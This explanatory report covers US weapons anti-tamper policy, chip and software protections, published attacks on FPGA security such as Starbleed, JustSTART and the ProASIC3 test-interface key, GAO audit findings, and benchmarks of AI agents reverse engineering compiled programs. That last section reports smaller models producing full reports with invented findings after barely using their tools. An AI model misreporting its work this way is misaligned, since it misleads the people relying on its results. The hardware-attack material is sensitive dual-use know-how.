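Anti-tamper exists partly to make arms sales possible. It can also delay them, because a program may have to redesign a weapon, test the new protection and wait for approval before delivering it. Breaking Defense reported that American manufacturers and foreign buyers had long complained about slow sales when President Trump signed Executive Order 14268 on 9 April 2025.

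The White House's *Reforming Foreign Defense Sales to Improve Speed and Accountability* defines exportability in terms very close to a description of anti-tamper. The order says it means identifying, developing and integrating "technology protection features" early in a weapon's development, so that the United States can export it. Trump gave officials 90 days to submit a plan for making exportability an early requirement and for merging the approvals for technology security and foreign disclosure. He also wanted the lists restricting certain sales to focus on the most sensitive technologies.

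By 2022 the Air Force was telling its program managers to include exportability features when they set requirements and to put the matching safeguards in the protection plan. The argument for starting early is strong, since engineers can fit a protected processor much more easily before they have settled the seeker's size, power supply and cooling. But someone has to pay for this work years before a foreign customer signs a contract. A program that is short of money may leave the work for a later export version, which then takes longer to deliver.

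Executive Order 14383, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*, of 6 February 2026, puts more weight on selling weapons abroad. In it, Trump told the department to produce a catalogue of weapons that the United States should encourage allies to buy. He also set up a task force to coordinate the strategy, and the services' acquisition chiefs must report to the task force on how they "ensure exportability of identified priority systems". The order calls for clear criteria on which weapons need enhanced monitoring after a sale, and for a simpler process when a buyer wants to pass a weapon to a third country, with "due consideration to technology security risks".

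Neither order mentions anti-tamper or changes anyone's duties under the directive. The department's lists from August and September 2026, months after both orders, still had the old texts. The Army missile would still need its plan and its evaluation, and the Air Force would still have to confirm that the missile met the requirements before export. It is less clear whether a merged process for technology security approvals would absorb the Air Force's check, because the orders do not specify which reviews they cover.

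The orders could still add to the anti-tamper work. Each additional country that holds the missile is another place where somebody may open one, and easier transfers to third countries would add more such places. Under the department's own method, greater exposure calls for stronger protection, or at least another review of the plan. Neither order sets aside money or reviewers for that work.

The argument for faster arms sales is that an ally who waits too long may buy from another country, and the United States then loses the sale and the influence that comes with it. But a delayed sale can usually go ahead later, while the United States cannot make an algorithm secret again after a foreign laboratory has read it. The new arrangements give more attention to lost sales and influence than to lost secrets. The 2026 order requires regular public figures on how the sales process performs, but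 nothing comparable for protection, where most results are secret. The task force includes the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, but not the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees anti-tamper.

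## How do the hardware and software protections work?

Engineers protect a weapon's electronics with nested barriers. A casing or coating makes the parts hard to reach, sensors detect attempts to reach them, and a chip holds the secret key needed to read the software. Engineers can also obfuscate the software, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand if an adversary gets it anyway.

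The specific protections in fielded weapons are classified. *Defense Acquisitions* (2008), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gave only two general examples: software encryption, and coatings that make it difficult to remove or dissect a component without damaging it. Public knowledge of how such protections work comes from university research on commercial chips and from civilian standards. Some military equipment contains the same chips, but manufacturers also offer defence and aerospace customers security features that outsiders rarely get to test. AMD, for example, typically reserves its chips' security monitor for those customers, according to *Chypnosis* (Mitard, Monfared and colleagues, 2025).

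### Coatings, meshes and sensors

The simplest barrier is a hard, opaque resin that engineers pour over a chip or circuit board. It hides the parts, and anyone who pries it off is likely to tear the parts off too. The resin works best against someone with one missile and ordinary tools, and less well against a state laboratory with several missiles to practise on.

A sensor mesh is meant to detect a more careful intruder. It is a sheet of fine conducting tracks around the circuit board or over the top of a chip, and a small circuit continuously measures the current through it. Drilling or cutting breaks a track or joins two together, which changes the measurement, and the device can then erase its keys. The measuring circuit needs power, so the mesh can't protect a missile on a workbench unless the missile has a working battery.

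The mesh also works only if the attacker has to go through it. In 2017 Shahin Tajik and colleagues defeated the encryption of a Xilinx chip by shining near-infrared light, which passes through silicon, onto the transistors from the back of the chip. A mesh over the front would not have detected the attack. The equipment was expensive, but a state could afford it.

Other attackers disturb the chip without opening the casing. An abnormal voltage, temperature or clock signal (the regular pulse that sets the pace of a chip's work) can make the chip skip a security check or reveal data. Chips can include sensors for these conditions. *NonSense* (Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) divides such a sensor into a part that detects the disturbance and a part that responds, for example by overwriting the key. Even if the sensor detects the attack, the protection fails unless the response finishes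 before the attacker gets what he wants.

### Where to keep the key

Designers can permanently store a key in a chip by blowing tiny fuses. The key needs no battery, but it stays in the chip when the power is off, so a laboratory can take as long as it needs to look for it.

They can instead put the key in a small memory powered by a battery. The memory loses the key when it loses power, so the tamper circuit only has to disconnect the battery to erase it. The battery needs maintenance, because a missile whose battery dies in storage also loses its key. This method assumes that nobody can read the memory while it has power, but researchers have since done so on commercial chips with a laser.

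A physically unclonable function, or PUF, lets a chip generate its key instead of storing it. No factory can make two transistors exactly alike. When a certain kind of memory powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny mismatches in its transistors. The pattern differs from chip to chip but is nearly the same every time on one chip. A circuit corrects the few cells that vary and turns the pattern into a key, which disappears when the power goes off. Because the key belongs to one chip, someone who copies the software to another chip gets the wrong key, and the software does not run.

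A PUF is secure only if the chip controls which designs can run on it. An attacker who can load their own design onto the chip can use it to read out the PUF's pattern. The chip therefore has to reject any design it cannot verify, and this check is a separate protection that may have its own flaws.

### A civilian yardstick

The best public scale for physical protection is NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (FIPS 140-3), a US standard for devices that hold keys and carry out encryption. It covers equipment that protects sensitive but unclassified information. It replaced a 2001 version and has four levels. The middle column below follows AMD's *Physical Security* and a summary by atsec (2019), a company that tests such devices. The right-hand column applies the levels to the invented missile from earlier.

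| Level | Physical protection | In the missile's seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective layer | An ordinary commercial chip |
| 2 | Signs that show tampering, and an opaque cover | A seal that breaks when somebody opens the housing |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, resistance to probing through openings, and detection and response at covers and doors | Opening the lid makes the chip erase its keys |
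| 4 | Detection and response around the whole enclosure, with protection against abnormal conditions and induced faults | Drilling through any side has the same effect |

A broken seal is useful to a bank that inspects its own machines, but not to a military whose missile is in a foreign laboratory. Level 3 is an obstacle, but its sensors cover only the doors, so a laboratory can cut through a wall. Level 4 most closely matches the problem that a missile designer faces.

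NIST calls the levels qualitative, and even Level 4 doesn't specify how long the protection would hold, which is what a program manager most needs to know. The rating also covers only the module. If the seeker decrypts its program in a Level 4 chip and then runs it on an ordinary processor next to the chip, the laboratory can attack the processor instead.

### Encrypting the software and checking it

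Encryption protects a program while it sits in storage. The manufacturer encrypts the seeker's software, stores the encrypted version in ordinary memory, and puts the key in a protected chip. When the missile powers up, the chip loads the software, decrypts it internally and runs it. Someone who copies the memory gets unreadable data. This protection works only if the attacker can't extract the key or look inside the chip while it runs.

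Much of the public research concerns field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), the chips in Woods's example. Military equipment uses them widely. Engineers configure an FPGA by loading a design from a file called a bitstream, the FPGA's equivalent of a binary. Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so they reload the bitstream at each start from a separate memory chip, where a laboratory can easily copy it. Manufacturers therefore introduced bitstream encryption around 2000. They also added authentication, a measure related to code signing that checks whether the bitstream is genuine and unaltered.

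Obfuscation becomes important once the attacker can read the program. A tool might break one calculation into many scattered steps, add branches that never run, or hide the order of the program's operations. The seeker still does the same job, but an analyst takes longer to find the part that recognises decoys. Designers can similarly obfuscate an FPGA design by adding dummy states to its control logic. Obfuscation makes the product bigger and slower. One published benchmark treated a 5 percent increase in chip area as realistic and 10 percent as acceptable for sensitive designs.

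Self-checking code is meant to prevent changes to a program. While the program runs, small routines add up the contents of its other parts and compare the totals with the expected values. If somebody has changed a part, the totals do not match, and the program can shut down or give wrong results. Designers often make the routines check one another, so that removing one sets off the rest.

Self-checking routines don't stop an analyst from reading the code. They also work only if the code they check is the code that the processor runs. In 2005 Glenn Wurster, Paul van Oorschot and Anil Somayaji showed that an attacker who controls the operating system can make the checks read a clean copy while the processor runs an altered one. This attack defeats the whole class of checks, whatever program they protect. Self-checking therefore adds the most protection when the processor itself is hard to tamper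 with.

### Can obfuscation ever be perfect?

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can perfectly obfuscate every program. Obfuscation is perfect if a person who can study the obfuscated code can't work out anything more than a person who can only give the program inputs and see its outputs.

"On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs" proves that no method can obfuscate every program so well that having the code reveals no more than using the program inside a sealed box. The proof constructs a program that, in simplified form, contains a secret and outputs it only when given a working copy of itself. Someone with the sealed box has no copy to feed in and can't write one without knowing what is inside. Someone with the obfuscated program can feed it to itself and get the secret, however heavily it is scrambled, because the obfuscated version works just like the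 original.

Nobody would write a missile seeker that way. The proof rules out a universal tool that can hide any program with guaranteed perfect secrecy, but it leaves open whether a seeker's algorithm can be hidden. A manufacturer that wants a guarantee needs a proof about its own program, and no such proof exists for the obfuscation tools in commercial use.

The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first plausible method in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published one based on well-studied mathematical assumptions.

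Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that this weaker kind of obfuscation is in one sense the best available, because whatever it leaks, every other program of similar size that does the same job would leak too. But a designer can't tell from this result what the program will leak. If every reasonably short program for separating aircraft from decoys reveals how it does so, the obfuscated version may too. The known methods are also far too slow for a seeker that has to process signals in flight.

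Even perfect obfuscation would not stop a laboratory from running the software unchanged on copied hardware, so designers also have to tie each copy of the software to its own chip.

### The military chip with a hidden way in

Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, reported a hidden way to bypass the security of the ProASIC3. This FPGA had a reputation for high security and came from Actel, an American company that had become part of Microsemi. The bypass had its own secret key, which the researchers extracted. With the key, an attacker could switch off the chip's protection, read the design, reprogram the chip or damage it permanently. Because the bypass was built into the silicon, no software update could remove it.

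An early draft had reached the internet that May, and a story spread that China had planted a backdoor in American military chips. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov denied ever claiming that. He was partly responsible for the misunderstanding, though, because on the same web page he reproduced a letter to government officials about an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer".

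Microsemi denied that the chip was designed with any way around a user's security, and said it could not check the claims because the researchers had not been in contact, according to New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim*. Schneier (2012), in *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips*, reproduced a longer version of the reply. In it, Microsemi said that it disabled the internal test facility in every chip it shipped, that only a customer's own passcode could open the facility, and that customers could choose a setting that blocked passcodes altogether.

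The researchers answered that they had extracted the key in one day and that four families of chips used the same key. They said Microsemi had not told customers about a special fuse they needed to set, and that even the strictest setting was open to attack. Errata Security (2012), an independent security blog, thought both sides might be right. On its reading, the chip had several levels of security, and customers were shipping products at a lower level than they realised.

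Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that the feature was a factory test interface. That makes sabotage very unlikely, although the confirmation is public only through him. The distinction matters less to a weapon designer, because a test interface with a discoverable key gives a laboratory access just as a deliberate backdoor would. Skorobogatov claimed that his technique could do in a day what older methods would need more than 1,000 years to do against a well-designed chip. He was promoting the technique to companies and governments, so that figure deserves some caution. Even if he overstated the speed by a large factor, a protection that looks good for decades can fail quickly when somebody finds a better way to measure the chip.

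### Starbleed

*The Unpatchable Silicon* (Ender, Moradi and Paar, 2020) describes a flaw called Starbleed that lets an attacker decrypt the protected design of any chip in Xilinx's 7-Series and load an altered design that the chip accepts as genuine. An older family, the Virtex-6, was partly vulnerable. Earlier attacks on the 7-Series encryption had needed physical access and usually costly equipment. Starbleed needed only the encrypted bitstream and a connection to the chip's configuration interface.

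The attack extracted a mid-sized chip's whole design in 3 hours and 42 minutes, and would take about ten hours on the largest chip. Two mistakes in the chip's protections made this possible. The chip acted on incoming data before checking that it was genuine, and the key for that check was inside the encrypted file, so an attacker who broke the encryption could forge the check as well.

The team told Xilinx about the flaw on 24 September 2019, and Xilinx confirmed it the next day. Xilinx also confirmed that the flaw could not be fixed without new silicon. At the time, the 7-Series brought in about 35 percent of Xilinx's revenue, and Xilinx had about half of the FPGA market. Products with FPGAs can last for decades, so many of the vulnerable chips are probably still in use.

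Ender and colleagues suggested obfuscation or circuit board changes for existing products, but these would only make the attack harder. The attack might work remotely, depending on how a product connects the chip to the outside world. Christof Paar, one of the three researchers, repeated that warning in a statement from CASA, a cybersecurity research centre in Bochum.

### What researchers have found since

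The 2020 paper reported that Starbleed did not affect Xilinx's newer UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips. In *JustSTART*, Ender, Hahn and colleagues (2024) no longer treated those chips as safe from Starbleed. They also found an unpatchable way to bypass authentication on both families, which would let an attacker load an altered design.

The researchers made this discovery with a tool they built and later released to the public. It sent the chip large numbers of slightly different bitstreams, up to about two million a day, and recorded anything unexpected. The tool rediscovered Starbleed automatically, though an engineer still had to choose what to look for and interpret the results.

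JustSTART breaks authentication but not encryption, and Starbleed works on the newer chips only if authentication is off. An owner who permanently enforces both authentication and encryption is safe from these attacks, but not every owner would know to do this. The 2024 paper criticized the official documentation as scattered and inconsistent. It also cited US National Security Agency guidance on military FPGAs that recommended authentication alone against an adversary who swaps the design. The guidance left designs that need secrecy to other documents. A program that followed only that advice on an UltraScale chip could have been vulnerable to JustSTART.

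Mitard and colleagues got around the sensors in Xilinx 7-Series chips by disturbing the power supply so that the chips froze. The frozen chips still held their secrets in memory, but the clock and voltage sensors didn't trigger erasure, and the researchers recovered secret data in two different ways. They assumed a well-equipped attacker who had the chip and an identical one to practise on, as a state laboratory with two captured missiles would.

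*NonSense* adds measurements of how sensors age, but it comes from the same Massachusetts institute, so it is not independent confirmation. The researchers ran a chip for 535 hours at 85 degrees Celsius and 20 percent above its normal voltage. The reading from one type of sensor fell by 44 percent, mostly in the first 100 hours, while the reading from another type changed by only 2.6 percent. The chip's built-in temperature sensor drifted upwards, then began returning an impossible value equivalent to absolute zero, without setting off an alarm.

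An alarm threshold set on a new chip may therefore be wrong a few years later, and the sensor may miss an attack or react when there is none. Cetin and colleagues tested only one commercial model, under harsh conditions, and did not test whether the older chip was easier to attack. A missile spends most of its life switched off, which probably slows this kind of wear. Still, sensors are usually trusted because they passed their tests when new, and a weapon may stay in service for 30 years.

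### Why designers combine protections

Every protection depends on an assumption about the attacker, and a state laboratory will eventually violate one of these assumptions. Combining protections helps when their assumptions differ. For the seeker, a coating makes the laboratory use up missiles, a mesh makes it work around live sensors, encryption forces it to find a key, and obfuscation slows it down once it has the key. Similarly, the owner of an UltraScale chip needs both encryption and authentication because researchers have broken each on its own.

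Adding layers helps much less if they depend on the same thing. In the *Chypnosis* experiments, the circuits meant to erase the data shared a power supply with the rest of the chip. A rapid drop in voltage stopped all switching, so those circuits could not act, whichever sensor was meant to trigger them. Cetin and colleagues recommend sensors and responses that work without the chip's clock, but these still depend on the supply voltage. Evaluators have to check whether barriers that look separate on a diagram share a battery or a chip.

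The department's process allows for this sort of judgement. AcqNotes, a reference site for defence purchasing staff, lists steps for choosing software protection that include identifying likely attacks, estimating how long exploitation would take and assessing the risk of each candidate technique. Public research shows how unreliable such estimates can be. In early 2019, a reasonable estimate for a 7-Series chip would have assumed that an attack needed an expensive laboratory and specialist skills, but a year later an attack took an afternoon.

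### When many weapons share one protection

Programs save money by sharing protections, because a generic technique spreads its cost over many weapons. More evaluators also get to test it. But an adversary who beats it in one weapon knows how to beat it in the others. GAO reported that by 2008 the Defense Department was paying small companies to develop generic anti-tamper techniques and had asked Sandia National Laboratories to study how well anti-tamper techniques work in general.

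How bad that is depends on what the weapons share. If they share only a type of chip, as with Starbleed, the laboratory still needs an example of each weapon and a few hours with it. But manufacturers are tempted to use one key for a whole product line because it makes keys much easier to manage. If every missile of the invented type had the same key, a laboratory that extracted it from one missile could read the software of all the others, including later updates, without opening another one.

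Even if a PUF gave each missile its own key, the Army would still have to encrypt the software separately for every missile. If it used the PUF only to encrypt one common software key, a laboratory that broke a single missile would get the common key.

Repairs to these protections are slow and incomplete. Researchers have built encryption engines in the reconfigurable part of an FPGA so that engineers can replace them when someone finds a flaw. Engineers can update the missiles the Army still holds this way, but missiles already in a foreign laboratory keep their old protection and secrets.

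Using a different technique in every weapon would limit the damage from any one break, but fewer people would check each technique for mistakes, and small teams can easily get cryptography wrong. Secrecy also makes techniques harder to attack while reducing the number of people who can check them. Huber and Scott reasonably called many techniques fragile, since publication gives an adversary a head start. But the Starbleed team started from Xilinx's official documentation and thought that a formal mathematical check of that design could have exposed the flaw before anyone made the chips. Outside researchers found that flaw and told the manufacturer, whereas the first outsiders to find a similar flaw in a classified technique may be working for an adversary and would not report it.

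## Which weapons are protected, and which are not?

Outsiders can't tell which US weapons have anti-tamper protection, and there is no known public count of protected programs. New weapons and weapons for export are the most likely to be protected, because anti-tamper policy has always concentrated on them. Older weapons that only US forces use are the least likely.

The best public evidence comes from two GAO audits, published in 2004 and 2008, and both relied on small samples. For the first, GAO collected data from 17 programs that either the department or its own auditors had picked out. Twelve reported having critical technologies, and GAO studied six in depth. For the second, GAO interviewed 14 program offices, half of which were not on any official list of programs considering or using anti-tamper. It withheld their names for security reasons and did not evaluate whether any program's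 protection was sufficient. The audits are therefore good evidence of how these decisions go wrong, but they can't show how often, or how long the protection would last in a foreign laboratory.

### Four hundred secrets, or fifty

In 2004 program managers looked for "critical technologies", an older term that overlaps with critical program information. A technology was critical if its compromise would make the weapon less effective, shorten its combat life or significantly change the program's direction. Department officials admitted this was subjective. One manager listed 400 critical technologies, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another manager treated a whole system as one critical technology, and the agency divided it into about 15.

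Two other managers said that their systems had no critical technologies until the committee that oversees stealth exports told them to reconsider. A third said that his program needed no protection because its critical technologies were all unclassified, but the policy covered unclassified technology too. His office estimated that US forces had already lost 30 of the systems in military operations, and the department had reported attempts to reverse engineer the technology.

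The most serious mistakes occurred when one program protected a technology and another did not. An intelligence official told GAO that two services had used the same critical technology, but only one had identified and protected it. Both systems eventually got protection, but the official said the same thing could happen again. Four years later, GAO found that one program had identified critical program information in its system, while another service had found none in a similar system and had no plans to protect it. Contractors who worked for several services asked why one protected a technology that another ignored.

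Part of the reason was that the services meant different things by "critical program information". The table shows the meanings GAO recorded in 2008.

| Who | What the term covered |
|---|---|
| Executive agent | All critical technologies |
| Army | Only critical technologies that were state of the art |
| Navy | Software, with hardware counted separately as "critical technologies" |
| One program in a joint office | Company proprietary information as well |

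A Navy program could therefore report all of its critical program information without listing a secret chip, and an Army program could leave out the same chip because it was no longer state of the art.

Of the five programs that had agreed on what to protect and reached the stage of choosing protections, four had trouble deciding how much was enough. Some programs received contradictory intelligence assessments, usually about how good a foreign country was at reverse engineering. The Defense Intelligence Agency group that produced many of these assessments completed none for about six months in 2006.

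The definitions still conflicted in 2023, when Woods proposed a single one for all the department's policies. He also described a deeper disagreement about who decides. For weapons that US forces will use, the official who approves the program weighs the risk, mainly considering cost, schedule and performance. For weapons that partners will buy, the decision is a matter of foreign policy. Two groups with different priorities can therefore review the same missile years apart, and the second may identify secrets that the first did not. As of September 2026, the Department of War still listed the 2015 edition of the instruction that was supposed to contain the single definition.

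### Nobody could see every program

Officials above the program managers could have caught some of these inconsistencies, but none of them had information on every program. In 2001 the department asked programs what protection they had. Not all answered, nobody checked the answers for consistency, and as of 2004 the executive agent had no plans to update the data. The agent's office had two full-time staff, and the anti-tamper contacts in the services had other duties. A program that decided it had no critical technologies did not need their agreement.

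By 2008 the rules required such a program to ask for agreement, and the executive agent's office had grown to four people. The Navy was also building a database of what programs across the department had identified as critical. The Army was contributing to it, but the Missile Defense Agency and the Air Force were not. The agency's information was too highly classified for the database, although the agency used other programs' entries to check its own decisions. The Air Force did not yet have the consent of all its commands, even though it was in charge of anti-tamper for the whole department.

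The Air Force's participation improved slowly. The DoD Inspector General (2012) found one Air Force program's data in a separate database, but noted that new guidance would let the service use the shared one. There is no public information on how complete the shared database is today.

The anti-tamper executive agent could apparently still be left out in 2019, when the department distributed a classified list of the programs and technologies it considered most critical. GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* (2021) reported that the list went to the three military departments but that the executive agent did not formally receive it. The agent's officials heard about the list through contacts in the services. Navy officials said the entries were too vague to guide protection. The department was already designing a more specific list, which would name a particular sensor, for example, instead of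 the whole weapon.

### What late protection costs

The 2004 audit is also the best public source on what anti-tamper costs a real program. Most of the programs that GAO visited had experienced or expected higher costs, and few had separate money for protection:

- One upgrade's protection added an estimated $31 million, or 10 percent, to total unit cost. Officials worried that the service buying the most units would have to buy fewer.
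- Another program needed $56 million more, also 10 percent, and was waiting for separate funding before it started.
- A third estimated $87 million to protect two technologies, with half going to tests, and thought that the work might take five years. It would go ahead only if the government approved the system for export.
- A contractor proposed $35 million of protection for a fourth. The program office rejected some of the techniques and signed for $12.5 million, and the work still contributed to a six-month delay.

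Nobody outside the fourth program can say whether it saved $22.5 million on unnecessary protection or left a gap.

Some techniques did not work at first. One program could not copy the protections of a similar system, so it tried a generic coating, which made its own system malfunction. A national laboratory's solution then melted key components. The contractor later developed a different coating and other protections that worked. Another program needed a technique for miniaturised parts, but the technique's due date had slipped from 2002 to 2006. In the meantime, US personnel guarded the equipment when it was used abroad, for example by locking it in a room. Guards can protect a radio at an allied base, but not a missile that the ally keeps.

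These problems were mostly worse in programs that had already reached design or production. Neither GAO nor the department had collected department-wide costs, so the figures can't support a general estimate of how much lateness adds to costs. Still, given these figures, a manager short of money might have preferred to find that nothing was critical.

### What the department did about it

GAO made five recommendations in 2004. The department accepted four but resisted a central review of what programs had identified as critical, and offered to standardise the process instead. GAO eventually recorded three of the five as implemented, because a July 2008 instruction assigned responsibility for a database, for training, and for identifying secrets early. It recorded the other two as not implemented because the department did not keep monitoring how well anti-tamper techniques worked after paying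 for one study, and never made a business case showing whether the program had enough people and money.

In 2008, GAO recommended that the department issue clear department-wide direction and give program managers better tools. GAO closed both recommendations as implemented. The tools were a set of guidelines and a two-day course. The direction was to be in a manual that the department was still writing and expected to finish by October 2013. A formal anti-tamper directive followed in 2015, 16 years after the first policy. In these records, "implemented" generally means that the department had issued a rule or started to write one. GAO's public records do not show whether programs followed the rules.

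In *Ensuring the Effective Protection of Technologies Critical to U.S. National Security Interests*, a web page archived in 2020, GAO continued to call for measures of how effective and timely the anti-tamper program was. The 2021 report made a similar recommendation about the department's wider effort to protect critical technologies. Department officials were considering letting each program office judge its own protection, and did not plan measures that would allow comparisons across the department. The department partially agreed with the recommendation.

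According to Woods, the experts who evaluate a weapon's finished protection give the program a report and a summary memo to help it decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The department could presumably use these reports to count the weapons with weak protection, but it has not published such a count.

### Why older weapons are the hardest

The guidelines of 2000 required programs to consider anti-tamper for new weapons, upgrades and exports. They did not require this for weapons past the design phase or in full production, unless the responsible official decided otherwise. Programs that considered protection did not always add it. One program had just received approval to begin development when the policy appeared, and its officials thought it was too late to add protection. They got an interim waiver and planned to add it only if the weapon was approved for export. The exported weapon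 might then be better protected than the one used by US forces, who could lose theirs in battle.

The exemption made practical sense because protection is hard to add to a finished design. A new part in a missile's seeker can change the missile's weight, heat and power use, and engineers may have to repeat expensive flight tests. An old processor may be too slow to decrypt its software at startup, and the housing may have no room for a sensor mesh or a battery. GAO warned that adding protection later can hurt a weapon's performance as well as raise its cost.

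The number of weapons also matters. One contractor in the 2004 audit estimated that protection would cost $3,372 per unit on future production. At that price, protecting 5,000 new missiles would cost about $17 million. Refitting that many existing missiles would almost certainly cost more, since someone would have to design the change, then open, modify and retest each one.

Even a successful refit covers only the missiles the United States can get back. An ally may not want to return its stock for months, and a rival that has already recovered a missile will not return it. Weapons can stay in service for decades, so many that were exempt in 2000 are probably still in use.

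### The weakest copy sets the limit

An older missile matters most when it contains the same secret as a new one. GAO wrote in its 2004 reply to the department that knowledge gained from unprotected systems could expose a critical technology and reduce the value of protecting it elsewhere.

Suppose the Navy designed a missile in the 1990s with a processor whose software distinguishes aircraft from decoys, and the United States has since sold the missile to a dozen countries. The Army now puts the same processor and software in its new missile, and adds encryption and a sensor mesh. The times below are invented.

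| | Older Navy missile | New Army missile |
|---|---|---|
| Protection around the processor | None | Encrypted software and a sensor mesh |
| Time for a rival to obtain one | 1 year | 4 years |
| Time to extract the algorithm | 3 months | 5 years |
| Total | 1 year 3 months | 9 years |

The rival will have the algorithm in 15 months. If the Army paid for ten years of resistance instead of five, the total for its own missile would rise to 14 years, but the rival would get the algorithm just as soon. The money would be better spent on the Navy's missile, if it could be spent there in time.

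The weakest copy can be one with better protection. If the Navy had never exported its missile and fired it only over deep water, a rival might need 20 years to obtain one. The Army's better-protected missile would then set the limit at nine years.

The Army's protection still has some value in the first case. A rival that wants to alter the new missile, or run its software on copied hardware, has to get past the new protections. If the Army has improved the algorithm since the 1990s, the improvements are also secret. But a decoy designed to fool the old version may well fool the new one, and a laboratory that knows the old version will know much better what to look for.

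The Army could write a substantially different algorithm, which would restore the secret but require new development and flight tests. It could also decide that the secret is already lost and stop paying to protect it. Either choice requires someone to notice that the Navy has the same processor, which is the purpose of the shared database. The second also requires someone to take the algorithm off the list of critical information, and the current instruction does not assign that job to anyone.

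## How well can AI systems analyse compiled software and firmware?

In tests published in 2026, the best AI models understood small compiled programs as well as skilled people did, in minutes rather than about an hour. An AI system built on an older model has also found real flaws in the firmware of consumer devices. Results are much less consistent on programs that are large, unfamiliar or deliberately hard to read, and nobody appears to have published a test on weapon firmware.

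In all of these tests, the AI started with a binary it could read, so the results apply to the invented missile only after a laboratory has extracted and decrypted the seeker's software.

### What a reverse engineer does with a binary

Analysts first determine which processor the file is for and whether it is compressed or encrypted. A disassembler then translates the binary into the processor's individual instructions. The translation is usually accurate but tedious to read, since one line of source code can become a dozen instructions. A decompiler reconstructs something that looks like source code, but it can't restore the programmer's names and comments, and it sometimes gets the logic wrong.

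Working out what the code means is harder. Analysts trace which functions call which and rename each one once they understand it, replacing a bare address with a name like "compare signal with stored pattern". They look for clues, such as a number that only one encryption method uses. They test their theories about what a function does, often by running the program in a debugger, which can pause it at any instruction and show what is in memory. Reading code without running it is called static analysis, and watching it run is called dynamic analysis.

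Language-model agents now attempt all of these steps. An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a tool, reads the result and chooses what to run next. In *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, Radey, West and Fawaz (2026) reviewed the published agent systems and found that most get their decompiled code from Ghidra or IDA Pro, the tools human analysts use.

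"Analysing a binary" can mean several things, and a test of one says little about the others.

| What the analyst recovers | What counts as success | What a laboratory could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable code | Code that behaves like the original and that a person can follow | Begin to study the seeker |
| The algorithm | A correct account of what the code does | Design a better decoy, or write its own version |
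| A flaw | A mistake in the code that an attacker can use | Make the seeker fail or misbehave |

Anti-tamper is mostly meant to protect the algorithm. A decompiler can produce readable code for an algorithm that nobody in the laboratory understands, and an agent can notice that a program copies data into a space too small to hold it without knowing what the data is for.

### Agents against people on small programs

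The most direct comparison between AI and human analysts tests how well they understand a program. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on two programs that 48 people had analysed in an earlier study. One program used a custom protocol with encoded and encrypted messages, and the other managed encrypted files. A written answer could earn up to seven points for each program, one for each thing the analyst should have worked out. Like the people, the models used IDA Pro and could not run the programs. Each model made five attempts at each program.

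| | Protocol program (out of 7) | File program (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten best people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The results for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 rule out their scoring more than one point below the ten best people on either program. No other model met that standard on both. The three models averaged about 11 minutes per program, while the ten best people averaged 75 minutes on the first and 47 on the second. Doria and colleagues ranked people by points per minute, so the models were faster than people chosen partly for their speed.

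However, the programs were small, and their source code was public before some of the models finished training, so those models may have seen it. The ten best people came from a group of volunteers that included novices, whereas a state laboratory would employ specialists. Another language model, GPT-5.1, marked the answers, but its marks matched the consensus of three human checkers in 94.5 percent of a sample of 200.

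The agents worked very differently from the people. When a person opened a function, they had already looked at it about four times out of five, compared with fewer than one in ten for the strong agents. The agents jumped around the program, read nearly all of it once and relied on still having the text available. They had tools for renaming functions and adding comments, but the agents never used them in the best runs.

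A laboratory that has stolen a secret algorithm may not want to send it to an American company's servers. It could instead download an open-weight model and run it privately. Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware, but Gemma 4 31B fits on a single graphics processor. Gemma scored 3.2 on the protocol program when it had to fetch the code piece by piece. With the whole decompiled program in its prompt, it scored 6.8 using IDA Pro's output and a perfect 7.0 using Ghidra's. There was no such jump on the file program, so the effect may depend heavily on the target, but it suggests that a weak result can come from a poor set-up as much as from a weak model.

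Smaller models also failed in a way that could mislead a laboratory. The agent scored zero in 17 runs, and in 12 of those it had barely used its tools but still produced a full report with invented findings. A laboratory would therefore have to check the agent's findings, which would use up some of the time the agent saved.

### Where agents get stuck

Most other tests use puzzles in which the agent has to find a hidden string of text or a password that the program accepts. These are easy to score because each answer is either right or wrong, but they measure understanding only indirectly.

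*CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) tested three models on 20 such programs, with five minutes for each. The models could run the programs as well as read them. The researchers generated 12 of the programs for the test, all of them tiny, with 17 to 54 lines of source code. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of these, Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven and Kimi K2 solved five. On the other eight, which were public exercises by outside programmers, the three models solved three, two and one. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $0.86 per generated program.

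Every failure in these runs was a timeout, not a wrong answer, and in some cases the agent had already found the relevant check but kept exploring. The results therefore show what an agent can do in five minutes, and are weak evidence of what it could do if a laboratory let it run for a week.

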